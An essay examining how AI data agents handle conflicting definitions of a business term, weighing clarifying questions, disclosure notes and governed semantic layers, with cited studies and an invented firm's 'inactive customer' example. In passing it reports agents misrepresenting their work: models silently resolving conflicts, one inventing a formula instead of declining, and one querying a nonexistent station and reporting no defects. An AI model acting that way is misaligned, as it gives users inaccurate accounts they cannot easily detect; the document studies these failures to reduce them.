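If the regret is zero, the same plan is best under every reading, so the agent has no reason to ask. In one task, a sweet manufacturer has to choose a blend of ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the manufacturer's profit but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent doesn't need to know it. Similarly, a customer who is inactive under all three definitions should receive the offer whatever the manager meant. A drawback of this measure is that it gives a far-fetched reading as much weight as a likely one, so one eccentric definition on an old wiki page could make the agent ask a question.

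The estimates can be rough when a mistake would be serious. For the mailing, if a useful reply is certain (r = 1), asking is worthwhile unless the agent is more than 98.75% sure of the definition. If the agent is 60% sure (p = 0.6), asking is worthwhile when the chance of a useful reply is above about 3%. The decision about the report is much more sensitive to the estimates. Asking stops being better than silently choosing a definition if p rises above 0.75 when r = 1, or if r drops below 0.625 when p = 0.6.

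### What a good question contains

A user who doesn't know that the sources conflict will be puzzled by "What do you mean by inactive?" because the word's meaning seems obvious to her. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists generic questions such as "Can you provide more details?" among the common failures, because they don't identify what is missing. The opposite mistake is to ask for something the user cannot know. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) give the example of asking someone who has reported a software fault about the internal state of the cache manager. They found that answerable questions tend to concern things the user can observe, and that adding more questions often left performance unchanged or made it worse.

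For conflicting definitions, a good question states the rival definitions, where each comes from and how the results differ, and it proposes a default. The agent in the invented firm might write:

> I'm ready to email the offer to inactive customers, but our sources define "inactive" differently. In my instructions, it means customers with no purchase in the last 90 days (3,800 people). In the data dictionary, it means those with no login in the last 30 days (5,200), and the status flag marks only those with cancelled contracts (1,100). Which group should get the offer? I suggest the first, because the offer is meant to win back buyers. I won't send anything until you reply.

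The manager can see from the counts why the question matters. Naming the sources lets her spot a definition she knows is out of date.

Putting all three definitions in one question also helps. Suppose the agent gives the purchase rule a probability of 0.6, the login rule 0.3 and the flag 0.1. If it asks only whether she means purchases and she says no, it would pick the login rule over the flag. It would still be wrong 10% of the time overall, an expected loss of 40 minutes. That question saves 120 of the 160 minutes the agent would lose on average by not asking, while the three-way question saves all 160. Developers can also train a model to prefer informative questions, as Deng, Li and colleagues did in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026).

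The proposed default is the most debatable part. It saves a busy user time, but she may accept it without thinking. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) mentions the alternative of showing the person counterexamples and getting an independent judgement before revealing the agent's recommendation. For a report, the convenience probably outweighs the risk, but there is a good case for leaving out the default before an expensive mailing.

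The agent should ask as soon as it knows that the conflict affects the task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 steps to build a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In the paper's tests on models such as GPT-5.2, clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work. But the agent needs to read the sources before it can ask a good question, because until then it doesn't know which definitions to offer.

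### Whom to ask

The person who set the task is the obvious one to ask, but she may not be responsible for the definition. She knows why she wants the mailing, while the data office knows whether its dictionary entry is meant to cover marketing, and a database engineer knows whether the flag changes when a customer cancels or when the contract runs out.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) helpfully proposes that a question to the user is appropriate if she can settle it just by stating her intention. The manager can say that she wants to reach people who have stopped buying, even if she doesn't know how many there are. But she may not know what the flag records, so the agent should ask the engineer about that.

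*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a way to route such questions. In its example, an employee asks a company chatbot whether parental leave covers adoption, which the policy document doesn't specify. The chatbot sends the personnel team a short question with possible answers and a default. It then stores the reply, so the team doesn't have to answer again when another employee asks three weeks later.

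Storing replies works well when whoever owns the policy has made a ruling, but it is risky when one user has only said what she means. If the sales manager says she means purchases, the agent knows what she wants for this mailing, but the firm as a whole may define the term differently. The agent should store her name and the task with her reply, and should not apply the reply to the product manager's next report. It should also state the definition in each report, so that anyone comparing March's 3,800 with April's 5,200 can see that the figures count different things. This addresses much of the worry that asking makes reports inconsistent.

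### When nobody is available, or nobody knows

Many agents run overnight, when a question may go unanswered for hours. Asking can still be worthwhile, because the agent can often wait. The formula makes asking look pointless here, with r close to zero, only because it assumes that the agent must act straight away. LookOut already did a version of this waiting. If the user ignored its question, it paused for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends limiting an agent to reversible actions when nobody can resolve an open question, and requiring explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

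In the invented firm, the agent could prepare all three lists and draft the email overnight, then leave the question for the morning. It could even send the offer to the customers who are inactive under every definition (at most 1,100). The agent should hold the emails until morning if the delay would lose the firm less than the 160 minutes it expects to lose by sending them on a guess. If the offer expires at midnight and waiting would mean a loss of 300 minutes, sending may be the better choice, and ideally the firm would tell the agent so in advance.

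The other objection is that users often don't know which definition they want. Sometimes they just don't know there is a choice, and a question listing the definitions tells them. A harder case is the manager who reads all three definitions and has no preference. She may pick one just to get rid of the question, and the agent would then record an answer no better than its own guess. Such replies should not count towards r.

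The agent can help the manager decide by asking about a concrete case, such as a customer who logs in every morning but last bought something a year ago. She may have no opinion about the wording of a data dictionary but still know at once whether this customer should receive the offer. If she doesn't know, the agent can ask the data office about the same case. If the data office has no answer either, the firm has not yet decided who its inactive customers are, and an agent that guessed would be making that decision for it.

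## The case for going ahead and reporting the conflict

An agent that asks a question has nothing to deliver until somebody replies. If it reports the conflict instead, it picks a definition, finishes the job and delivers the result with a note explaining the conflict. The sales manager gets her figure for inactive customers straight away, based on purchases. She only has to write back if she meant logins, and the agent then reruns a query that takes seconds. A question would need a reply every time. This is why, for the report, disclosure had a lower expected loss than asking in the earlier calculation. Disclosure may also suit a manager who has no view on definitions in the abstract but can tell at a glance that 5,200 is not the number she wanted.

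The argument holds only if the work is easy to undo or redo and the user reads the note and acts on it. The first condition depends on the task, and there is little evidence for the second.

### Three forms of disclosure

The shortest form gives only the definition used, as in "3,800 customers are inactive (no purchase in the last 90 days)". That keeps reports comparable. But strictly speaking, the agent has still made the choice silently, because the manager doesn't learn that the data dictionary has a different rule and so has no reason to question this one.

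A fuller note also names the definition the agent rejected. The manager then knows that the firm's sources disagree, and she may know that one of them is out of date. To tell whether the disagreement matters, she also needs the result under each definition, which the third form provides. Producing three counts takes the agent almost no work. Three versions of a forty-page market analysis would take much more, so the agent might write one version and say only how many customers would be classified differently.

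For the report, a note of the third kind could read:

> Of our 10,000 customers, 3,800 are inactive, which my instructions define as having bought nothing in the last 90 days. The data dictionary defines it as not having logged in for the last 30 days, which would make it 5,200, and the status flag counts only customers with cancelled contracts, which would make it 1,100. I can redo the report with either of those definitions if you prefer.

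The figure and its condition come first, so a reader who stops after one sentence still knows what the agent counted.

Suppose the agent emails the offer to those 3,800 people and then sends the manager the same note. If she meant logins, at least 1,400 customers who should have received the offer did not, and the agent can still send it to them. If she meant the flag, at least 2,700 people received an offer that the firm never intended to make, and the agent cannot unsend it. She can then use the note only to identify the people to whom she owes an apology or a discount.

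Sending the note before the emails would help, but if the agent then waits for her answer, it is asking a question rather than going ahead. If it says it will send the emails in an hour unless she objects, it is treating her silence as consent, when she may be in a meeting and not have seen the note.

### Detecting a conflict and mentioning it

Models can often find a conflict when told to look for one, but they seldom mention it unprompted. The clearest measurement comes from *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025), which tested models on instructions that nobody could fully obey. The researchers wrote 100 simple requests, such as asking for an email or a travel plan, and had GPT-4o add requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new requirements that contradicted the existing ones. One request, for example, called for an email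 of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Two people checked and corrected the conflicts, and a third reviewed them. They removed doubtful cases, such as "brief" against "150 to 200 words", because a brief email has no fixed length. Adding one contradiction at a time gave 864 conflicting instructions.

He and colleagues first asked each model whether an instruction contained a conflict, mixing in the 100 conflict-free originals. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts that the model reported. Random guessing scores about 49. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3, while some of the smallest open models did worse than guessing. Models spotted conflicts between two requirements of the same kind more easily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7 on these and 74.6 on conflicts between different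 kinds, such as a required phrase and a required tone.

Then they simply gave six models the conflicting instructions and sorted 3,600 responses into four classes:

- The model answers without acknowledging the conflict.
- It points out the conflict and asks the user to clarify.
- It points out the conflict, resolves it itself and answers.
- It does something else, such as refusing for an unrelated reason.

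The third class is disclosure. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised them most often, in 45% of cases, asking about them in 36% and disclosing them in 9%. The Claude models raised conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts but mostly didn't mention them.

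He and colleagues also tried prompting the models to check for conflicts first and to ask about any they found. For instructions with a single conflict, the table shows the models' detection scores and how they behaved with and without this prompt.

| Model | Detection score (F1) | Told the user without the prompt | Asked with the prompt | Asked with the prompt when nothing conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
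| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6 | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.0 | 4% | 84% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6 | 18% | 82% | 28% |

So the models had the ability but rarely showed it when given an ordinary request. A model that said nothing may have noticed the conflict and ignored it, or may never have compared the two requirements, and we can't tell which from the responses alone. Either way, the user didn't learn about the conflict. In a smaller test of three kinds of conflict, models were more likely to follow whichever requirement came later, so the order of the sentences partly determined the result without anyone knowing.

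He et al. regard asking as the best response. I would not go that far for this kind of work, because a five-sentence email with a line explaining that the request also called for ten is quick to read and replace. The results also apply only partly to conflicting definitions. Each conflict in the test appeared within a single message, whereas an agent may find its definitions in three different places, which probably makes the conflict easier to miss. The newest model tested dates from September 2025.

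### Stated assumptions in long research tasks

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues tested deep research agents on questions with missing details. These agents search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. To see what people leave out of a first attempt, the team collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers. These queries mostly left out the scope of the question, the precise technical term or what the person wanted from the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and ran three agents on them.

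They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of recognising that anything was missing. These are the rates for questions stripped of every such detail, with the range across the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
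| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The reports' scores, measured against what the full question had asked for, fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark, but the accuracy of their citations did not decline significantly. A reader who checked the references would therefore have found nothing to suggest that the report answered a different question.

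Stating an assumption did not keep scores from falling, and in three of the four conditions they fell further than when the agent recognised no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a gap when it is small enough to guess correctly and mention it when they are unsure. If so, reports with stated assumptions scored lower because their questions were harder.

This result also doesn't show that disclosure failed, because only the first answer was scored, and the purpose of stating an assumption is to let the user respond to it. One question concerned the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. When the name was replaced with "a fungus", DR Tulu wrote that it would interpret the nets in two different systems, and its score dropped from 0.75 to 0.25. A researcher who read that sentence could have supplied the species in one message. If the agent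 had chosen some other fungus without saying so, she might have read several pages before noticing.

### Whether people read the note and act on it

The most damaging objection to disclosure is that nobody reads the notes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 11% said they did so when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. A count made under the wrong definition doesn't look suspicious, because someone who should have been given 5,200 sees nothing odd about 3,800. The respondents also disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred specific advice to check something, which favours a note naming the two definitions over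 a standing disclaimer.

Reading a warning may not be enough either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning of possible distortion before they edited an AI-written paragraph, and again before they chose which version they preferred. They still endorsed the AI's text as a reflection of their views. However, the warning was generic and didn't identify a particular sentence to fix.

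Placement seems to matter a great deal. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, showed 90 people ten statements about website visits, four of them false. Some of the false ones gave a figure for the wrong group, such as a percentage for visitors aged 45 to 70 that really covered every age, which is much the same mistake as counting customers under the wrong definition. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code, and a third saw the steps of the calculation beside the number with any mismatch in red. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), they rated the false statements like this:

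| What participants saw | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | 1.63 |
| The statement and the code | 0.03 |
| The steps, with the mismatch in red | −2.17 |

So a disclosure should appear next to the figure, not in a footnote or in code that the user could inspect. But these participants were told to judge each statement in turn, which a busy manager may not do, and Law and colleagues measured what people believed, not what they decided. Participants who saw the mismatches also rated the chatbot as less reliable overall than those who saw the code did, which a company selling an agent might not welcome.

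Direct evidence on whether users act when an agent tells them which definition it used is hard to find. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers with 52 respondents, did not measure whether anyone noticed the disclaimer. The closest evidence is an experiment with three groups of five people in *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of the same name that watches a data-analysis agent and attaches warnings to doubtful steps. More than half of the warnings concerned unchecked assumptions about what the data contained. Participants using MUSE asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about method, such as testing a model on a single split of the data. Warnings about how to interpret the domain or the columns, which are closest to a conflict over "active customer", led to only two revisions and one query. Chen and colleagues think people act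 on a warning when the fix is obvious but not when it requires knowledge of the field.

They also found that participants resolved more warnings when the fix took less effort. Those who saw the warnings in a display without repair tools resolved 0.8 of them on average, against 2.8 for those who could revise the step on the spot. The groups were small, so the figures are rough, but they suggest giving the manager a button marked "Count logins instead (5,200)" so that she doesn't have to write a new request. The change also has to take effect. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes an earlier tool that let users edit the assumptions behind an analysis, but the model sometimes appeared to ignore the edits. An agent that redoes a report should therefore state the new definition in the new version.

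### When a program reads the output

If the agent writes its figure to a dashboard, the dashboard keeps the number and drops the warning about the conflicting definitions. Another agent could read the warning but may leave it out when it passes the figure on. The agent can partly fix this by putting the definition in the column name, such as "inactive_no_purchase_90d" instead of "inactive", so that it stays with the data. A program that looks for the old name will then stop with an error, which is a nuisance but better than mixing two definitions in one chart.

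This objection also shows that whether a report can be undone depends partly on how it is used. If a marketing system reads the agent's list every night and emails everyone on it, writing the list is as irreversible as sending the emails. An agent that doesn't know what happens to its output can't safely assume that somebody will have time to correct it.

### A wrong assumption at the start of a long task

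Redoing two hundred steps takes far more work than redoing a count, which takes almost none. In the tests by Gulati and colleagues, correcting the goal helped little after the first tenth of the work, but supplying missing information about which data to use helped until about the halfway point. A definition could resemble either case, depending on whether it shapes the whole analysis or affects only one table.

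A note attached to the finished report comes even later. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had to repair work in progress, whereas a user who reads the note can have the agent start over. That recovers the result but wastes the first run and the time she spent waiting for it.

The agent can avoid much of the waste by disclosing its choice of definition when it makes it, rather than when it finishes the task. It can post "I'm counting purchases, not logins; stop me if that's wrong" and keep working. It can also keep the definition in a single query that later steps refer to, so that if the definition changes, those steps only need to be rerun, not rewritten. Neither measure helps much if nobody will check on the work until morning and the report's conclusions depend on the definition throughout, so in that case asking at the start is more useful than leaving a note.

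### Too many notes

An agent that reported every discrepancy would bury the important ones. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 people using commercial agents, some participants complained that dense, uniformly formatted logs hid the key milestones. If the sales report came with twelve caveats and only the ninth changed the count from 3,800 to 5,200, the manager would probably miss it.

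The usual reply is to report only the conflicts that change the result. Suppose one source includes today in "the last 90 days" and another does not, and the difference affects four customers. The agent can leave that out of the summary and record it in an appendix. It has to run the query both ways to know that only four customers are affected, which is quick for a count. For a mailing list, it should compare the names as well as the totals.

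How large a difference must be to be worth reporting depends on what the figure is for. If the manager has 4,000 vouchers to give away, she has enough whether the figure is 3,700 or 3,800, but if it is 4,010 rather than 3,990, she will run out. An agent that doesn't know about the vouchers can't tell which differences matter, so it should set a low threshold for reporting and list the largest differences first.

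False alarms add to the clutter. In *ConInstruct*, the prompt that made GPT-4o report real conflicts also made it report nonexistent ones in 40% of the instructions that had no conflict. A mistaken note does less harm than a mistaken question because the user still gets her result, but after enough of them she will start skipping the notes. Accurate notes have the same effect if they never change. If the manager reads the same sentence about purchases and logins every month, she will stop noticing it, yet the agent has no good reason to drop it until somebody at the firm settles the definition.

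## The case for settling definitions before the agent starts

Supporters of settling definitions in advance argue that the firm should choose a definition, give it an owner and make every tool use it before any agent starts work. They object that a rule of precedence, a question or a note only deals with a conflict the agent has already run into. The conflict itself remains, because the agent did not create it and cannot end it. If the sales manager explains on Monday that she means purchases, the product manager's agent will still run into the same three definitions on Tuesday, and so will the analyst who prepares the board's figures by hand.

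Firms usually keep such a governed definition in a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this replaces the ill-defined problem of translating any question into SQL with a much narrower one. The agent only has to match the question to a list of approved business terms, and software can do the rest of the translation.

### From a definition to a query

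Suppose the invented firm settles on purchases. Its data office might write this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Active customer |
| Owner | Head of the data office |
| Condition | At least one completed purchase in the 90 days before the report date |
| What to count | Customers, not purchases |
| Opposite | Inactive customer: any other customer |
| Other names | Live customer, current customer |
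| Version | 3, in force since 1 June 2026 |

The layer also records which table lists the customers, which lists the purchases and which column links the two. When the sales manager asks how many customers are inactive, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent looks up "inactive" in the layer's vocabulary and finds the entry.
2. It sends the layer a short request that names the measure (inactive customers), the report date and any breakdown, such as by region. It doesn't write any SQL.
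3. The layer reads the condition in the entry and works out which tables and columns it needs.
4. It adds any limit on which customers this manager may see. Here there is none.
5. It writes the query, runs it and returns 3,800, along with the name and version of the definition.

The query might look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1
  FROM purchases p
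  WHERE p.customer_id = c.customer_id
    AND p.status = 'completed'
    AND p.purchase_date >= DATE '2026-12-05' - INTERVAL '90' DAY
);
```

It counts the customers who have no completed purchase in the last 90 days. The language model's work ends with the second step. Ordinary software then builds the query, so the same request always produces the same query, and a dashboard that sends the request gets the same figure as the agent. The layer also prevents errors unrelated to the choice of definition. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to count repair orders but counted the lines on them instead, so an order with four lines was counted as four orders.

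*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) calls this the runtime form of a semantic layer. In the context form, the firm writes its definitions in a document, puts it in the model's prompt and relies on the model to write SQL that follows the definitions.

Neither form resolves the conflict while the old definitions remain in place, because an agent that can read the layer, its instructions, the data dictionary and the status column has four sources instead of three. The firm also has to replace the rule in the instructions with a pointer to the layer, correct the dictionary and give the status column a clearer name, such as "contract_status".

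### What governed definitions do for accuracy

Many of the published figures come from companies that sell semantic layers. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for one of them, Cube, so their result is worth following up but isn't a neutral measurement. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 100 questions about a public retail dataset. Each model answered once with only the structure of the tables and once with an added four-kilobyte document of definitions, which specified, for example, whether "sales" means online sales or all sales. With the document, all three models answered about 68% of the questions correctly, up from between 45.5% and 50.5%. The choice of model made almost no difference, but nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

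That test covered the context form. For the runtime form, which Cube sells, Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test by another vendor, dbt Labs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2% through a semantic layer and 90.0% when it wrote its own SQL. Its failures with the layer were usually refusals to answer, so a manager would at least know that she didn't have her figure. When it wrote its own SQL, its failures tended to be wrong numbers stated confidently.

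Pillai, an architect at the car-services company Cox Automotive, tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three increasing levels of help. He asked it 100 questions about invented car-dealership data, then 40 about real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator.

| What the model had | Correct, invented data | Omitted a required condition, invented data | Correct, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 0% | 78% | 65% |
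| Approved definitions too | 50% | 0% | 68% |
| Definitions, access rules and automatic checks | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The zero in the first row is not as bad as it looks, because the model couldn't have inferred the invented company's definition of "service revenue" from the table structure. The term counts only closed orders, retail customers, posted lines and active dealers. The definitions alone eliminated that kind of error.

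Pillai credits the further gain, from 50% to 95%, to enforcement, in which software checks each query against the rules and sends back any that break them. But only the full system received the rules on which dealers each user may see. The checks sent back a query for just 9 of the 82 questions that required a query, so most of the gain probably came from the extra information. Enforcement is still useful as a guarantee. Across four models, including a much weaker one, no final query omitted a required condition or exceeded the user's permissions, although this is partly because the scoring used the same checks as the system.

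When the layer has no entry for a term, the answer depends on the model's judgement. One question in a harder set of 40 asked about "year-over-year change", which had no approved definition. Claude Opus 4.8 should have refused, but it made up a formula in all three runs.

Both experiments compared one definition with none. They are good evidence that a model can apply a single clear definition, but neither included a second, conflicting one. So they don't show how the models would have behaved if the old data dictionary had still been available.

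### Why one word may need several definitions

When a firm tries to set a single definition of "active customer", each department has a reason to keep its own. If the firm adopts the purchase rule for everyone, the legal team, which needs to know whom the firm has obligations to, will have to invent a new term or quietly keep using its old definition.

Domain-driven design, an approach to software from Eric Evans's 2004 book, treats conflicting definitions as normal. Evans (2015), in *Domain-Driven Design Reference*, holds that any large project contains several models of its subject, because different groups of users do different jobs. Problems arise when programmers combine code built on different models without noticing. His remedy is to set an explicit boundary, often around one team or subsystem, within which a model applies. He calls this a bounded context. People inside the boundary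 keep their terms strictly consistent and don't worry about how others use the same words.

*Bounded Context* (2014) describes an electricity company where "meter" could mean the grid's connection to a place, its connection to a customer, or the device on the wall, which could be replaced. Staff could handle the ambiguity in conversation, but software could not. The article names "customer" and "product" as words that often cause this problem. In *Buzzword-free Bounded Contexts* (2014), a product is something with pictures and reviews to the sales department, a box on a shelf to the warehouse, and a parcel weighed with its packaging to the shipping department. Nobody in these departments misunderstands the word until developers put all three kinds of product in one database table.

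The invented firm could follow this advice by keeping all three definitions and labelling each with its scope:

| Scope | Entry | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Active buyer | Purchase in the last 90 days |
| Product | Active user | Login in the last 30 days |
| Legal | Customer under contract | Nobody has cancelled the contract |

The two approaches are compatible, because a semantic layer can hold three definitions as easily as one. Both reject the original arrangement, in which one unlabelled term had three meanings. If someone asks for "active customers" without saying which definition they mean, supporters of a single definition would have the layer give everyone the same figure, while on Evans's approach the term has no meaning until the agent knows whose context it is in.

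The agent can often tell which definition applies from who is asking, since a sales manager who wants a sales report presumably means buyers. It's harder when a request involves more than one department, such as when the product manager wants a list for a sales campaign, or when the board wants one figure for the whole company. The firm probably needs to pick one meaning for figures that leave the department and print its full name beside the number. Merging the definitions inside a department would gain little and deprive two of the teams of a measure that suits their work.

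### What companies report

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool for OpenAI's staff that ran on GPT-5.2 and worked with about 70,000 datasets. One employee complained that many tables looked alike and that some included logged-out users while others didn't. An agent that counts users from the first plausible table chooses a definition of "user" without saying so.

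The team gave the agent six layers of context:

- the structure of the tables and the queries that people have run on them;
- descriptions of tables and columns by people who know the subject;
- an analysis of the code that builds each table, which can reveal, for instance, that a table leaves out some kinds of traffic;
- company documents, including the official definitions of key measures;
- corrections that the agent has saved from earlier conversations;
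- live queries, for when the other layers are empty or out of date.

OpenAI's agent uses governed definitions, but it also asks when a request is unclear. If nobody replies, it falls back on a default, such as the last 7 or 30 days when the user gave no dates, and summarises its assumptions beside the answer. A default date range is fairly safe because readers can easily see the dates on a chart, but a default about logged-out users would be riskier because readers couldn't detect it from the chart's shape.

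Users can save a correction for themselves or for the whole company. A company-wide correction could impose one user's meaning on everyone.

Xu and colleagues report that these layers greatly reduce errors and that the team tests the agent against queries written by hand, but they publish no accuracy figures. They do include two screenshots that compare the agent's speed on one question, about logged-in users of image generation. The agent took 82 seconds with its saved corrections and was still working after 22 minutes without them.

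Emma Tang, who runs OpenAI's data infrastructure, told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that one user noticed two dashboards disagreed on the growth in Plus subscribers, and the agent traced the gap to five separate factors. She also called overconfidence "a really big problem", because the model would report that it had found the right table and start its analysis. Her team now prompts it to compare more tables first, and marks certain dashboards and executive reports as sources of truth. The team's figure of two to four hours saved per query is only an estimate. Tang's admission about overconfidence is more informative, since it suggests that even an agent with plenty of context tends to choose a table too soon.

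The term "active customer" has a close parallel in the broadband industry. In *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises*, Qiu (2026) draws on work at a bank, a broadband provider and a large technology company. He says "active subscriber count" may mean one thing to the finance team and another to the people who run the network. He recommends one governed calculation, with explicit rules for trial, pending and suspended accounts. Qiu states that he is documenting practice and measured no outcomes, so his account supports the claim that the problem exists but not that the remedy works.

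One of Qiu's examples shows a risk in merging definitions too eagerly. A subscriber orders fibre broadband and the network system switches it on, but a change in identifier format keeps the order from reaching billing. The subscriber is now active on the network but missing from the billing system. Qiu would catch this by matching the two systems' records and listing every mismatch for someone to investigate, which works only if the company keeps both counts. If it had adopted the billing definition everywhere and discarded the other, the unpaid connection would have been much harder to find.

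*The Case for a Semantic Layer*, a May 2026 briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (Lefebvre, Wixom and colleagues, 2026), makes the business case. Its main example is Healthcare IQ, which analyses purchasing data for hospitals. One hospital might list "Sterile Gauze Pad, 4x4" where another used the code "SG-44-STR", and the company's software mapped both to one product. According to the briefing, this automated 80% of the effort of taking on a new hospital. Healthcare IQ had two names for one thing, which a list of synonyms can handle, but the invented firm has one name for two things, so somebody has to decide which is meant.

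Lefebvre and colleagues also report a 2024 survey of 349 executives. Among organisations with well-developed practices for describing and organising data, 46% rated themselves effective at making money from data, compared with 14% in a group containing most of the other organisations. The executives rated both their organisation's data practices and its success, and a well-run company may be good at both, so the survey cannot establish that the definitions caused the success.

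### When a settled definition changes

When a firm revises a definition, queries written for the old version can remain in spreadsheets, scheduled reports or an agent's memory. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find such queries. In its example, a revenue report for January, the old definition subtracts a refund from the month in which the firm pays it, and the new one subtracts it from the month of the original sale. A January sale of 100 counts as 100 under both definitions until the customer gets 20 back in February. January's revenue then falls to 80 under the new definition but stays at 100 under the old one.

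So a query can give the right answer today and still follow the wrong definition. If D₀ is today's database, q the query and C the definition, agreement today means only that

q(D₀) = C(D₀)

whereas a query that really follows the definition satisfies

q(D) = C(D) for every permissible database D.

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested SQL that small, locally run models had written for 32 invented revisions. They checked 192 query-definition pairs, and the query broke the definition in 144. In 63 of those, the query still returned the correct figure on the current data, so anyone who compared only current figures would have missed the fault.

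Outdated definitions caused only some of the errors. In an earlier pilot with two small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, 42 of 48 queries failed the new definition after a revision, but 34 of the 48 had already failed the old definition, which the model had written them to follow. The most common fault was a SQL mistake that made the total zero when there were no refunds to subtract. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, so outdated definitions would account for a larger share of their errors.

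The method for catching these faults is more useful than the failure rates. The team ran each query on eight small made-up databases, chosen so that different definitions would give different results. In the pilot, this caught 101 of 104 faulty queries and flagged none of the 33 that had passed every test. Comparing results only on current data caught 61 of the faulty queries. When the same two models judged the queries by reading them, they caught nearly all the faulty ones, but with the original prompt one model also rejected 29 of the 33 sound queries and the other rejected 32.

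The hypothetical firm could apply this idea with a single test customer. If it shortens its period from 90 days to 60, the test customer should have last bought something 75 days ago. Any saved query that still counts this customer as active uses the old definition.

Zhu and colleagues prefer to have a semantic layer generate the query whenever the layer fully covers the request. To change a definition, the firm then edits one entry, and every later request uses the new version. The sample entry has a version number and a start date because someone who asks for last year's figure as the firm originally reported it needs last year's definition.

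Several agents can also use different versions of the definitions at the same time. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, reports this from a trial of a multi-agent factory system at Siemens Digital Industries Software. Nothing ensured that all the agents used the same version, so one could work from the first version of the station list while another worked from the second. Agents also used different names for the same machine, such as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" and "North Machining Area". Chethan gives no figure for how often these problems led to a wrong answer.

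He did measure a related fault. In 72 tool calls, the model Qwen3-32B invented 43% of the identifiers when it could enter any text. One agent queried the database for station "BOND-1", which did not exist, received no rows and reported that the bonding station had no defects. The real bonding station had the worst defect rate on its line that week. When the tools accepted only identifiers from the shared ontology, the rate of invented ones fell to zero, more or less by design. Agents can still use different versions of a shared ontology, so each should report its version along with its answer, and a task should keep to one version from start to finish.

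### Checking the prompt in advance

An organisation looking for conflicts to remove can sensibly start with the agent's own instructions, because several people may have added to them over many months. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) presents a tool that checks these instructions in two ways before anyone runs the agent.

The first uses fixed rules. A person or program cuts the prompt into blocks and labels each by subject and type, such as command, prohibition or information. The tool then compares pairs of blocks on the same subject and reports a contradiction if one requires what the other forbids. Other rules detect repeated instructions, unclear priorities and hidden dependencies.

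Mason applied this approach to a February 2026 version of the published prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt had 1,490 lines in 56 blocks. He labelled 21 problems by hand, including four direct contradictions. One part of the prompt required the agent always to use a task-list tool, while the instructions for saving and submitting code prohibited it. He judged that an automatic check could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model.

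In the second, looser method, Mason gave the prompt to a series of language models and asked each to note anything interesting that the previous ones had missed. Across the prompts of Claude Code and two other coding agents, this produced 152 findings for $0.27 in fees. In October 2026, he published a correction saying that nobody had recorded whether each finding was real, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The fees also don't cover the time somebody must spend checking the findings.

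Mason argues that an agent that has to act on a contradictory prompt is badly placed to detect the contradiction, because it smooths over the difference to get on with the task. The *ConInstruct* results fit this well, since models found most conflicts when told to look but rarely mentioned them otherwise. However, Arbiter reads only text and doesn't observe the agent at work, so a contradiction it finds may never affect the agent's behaviour.

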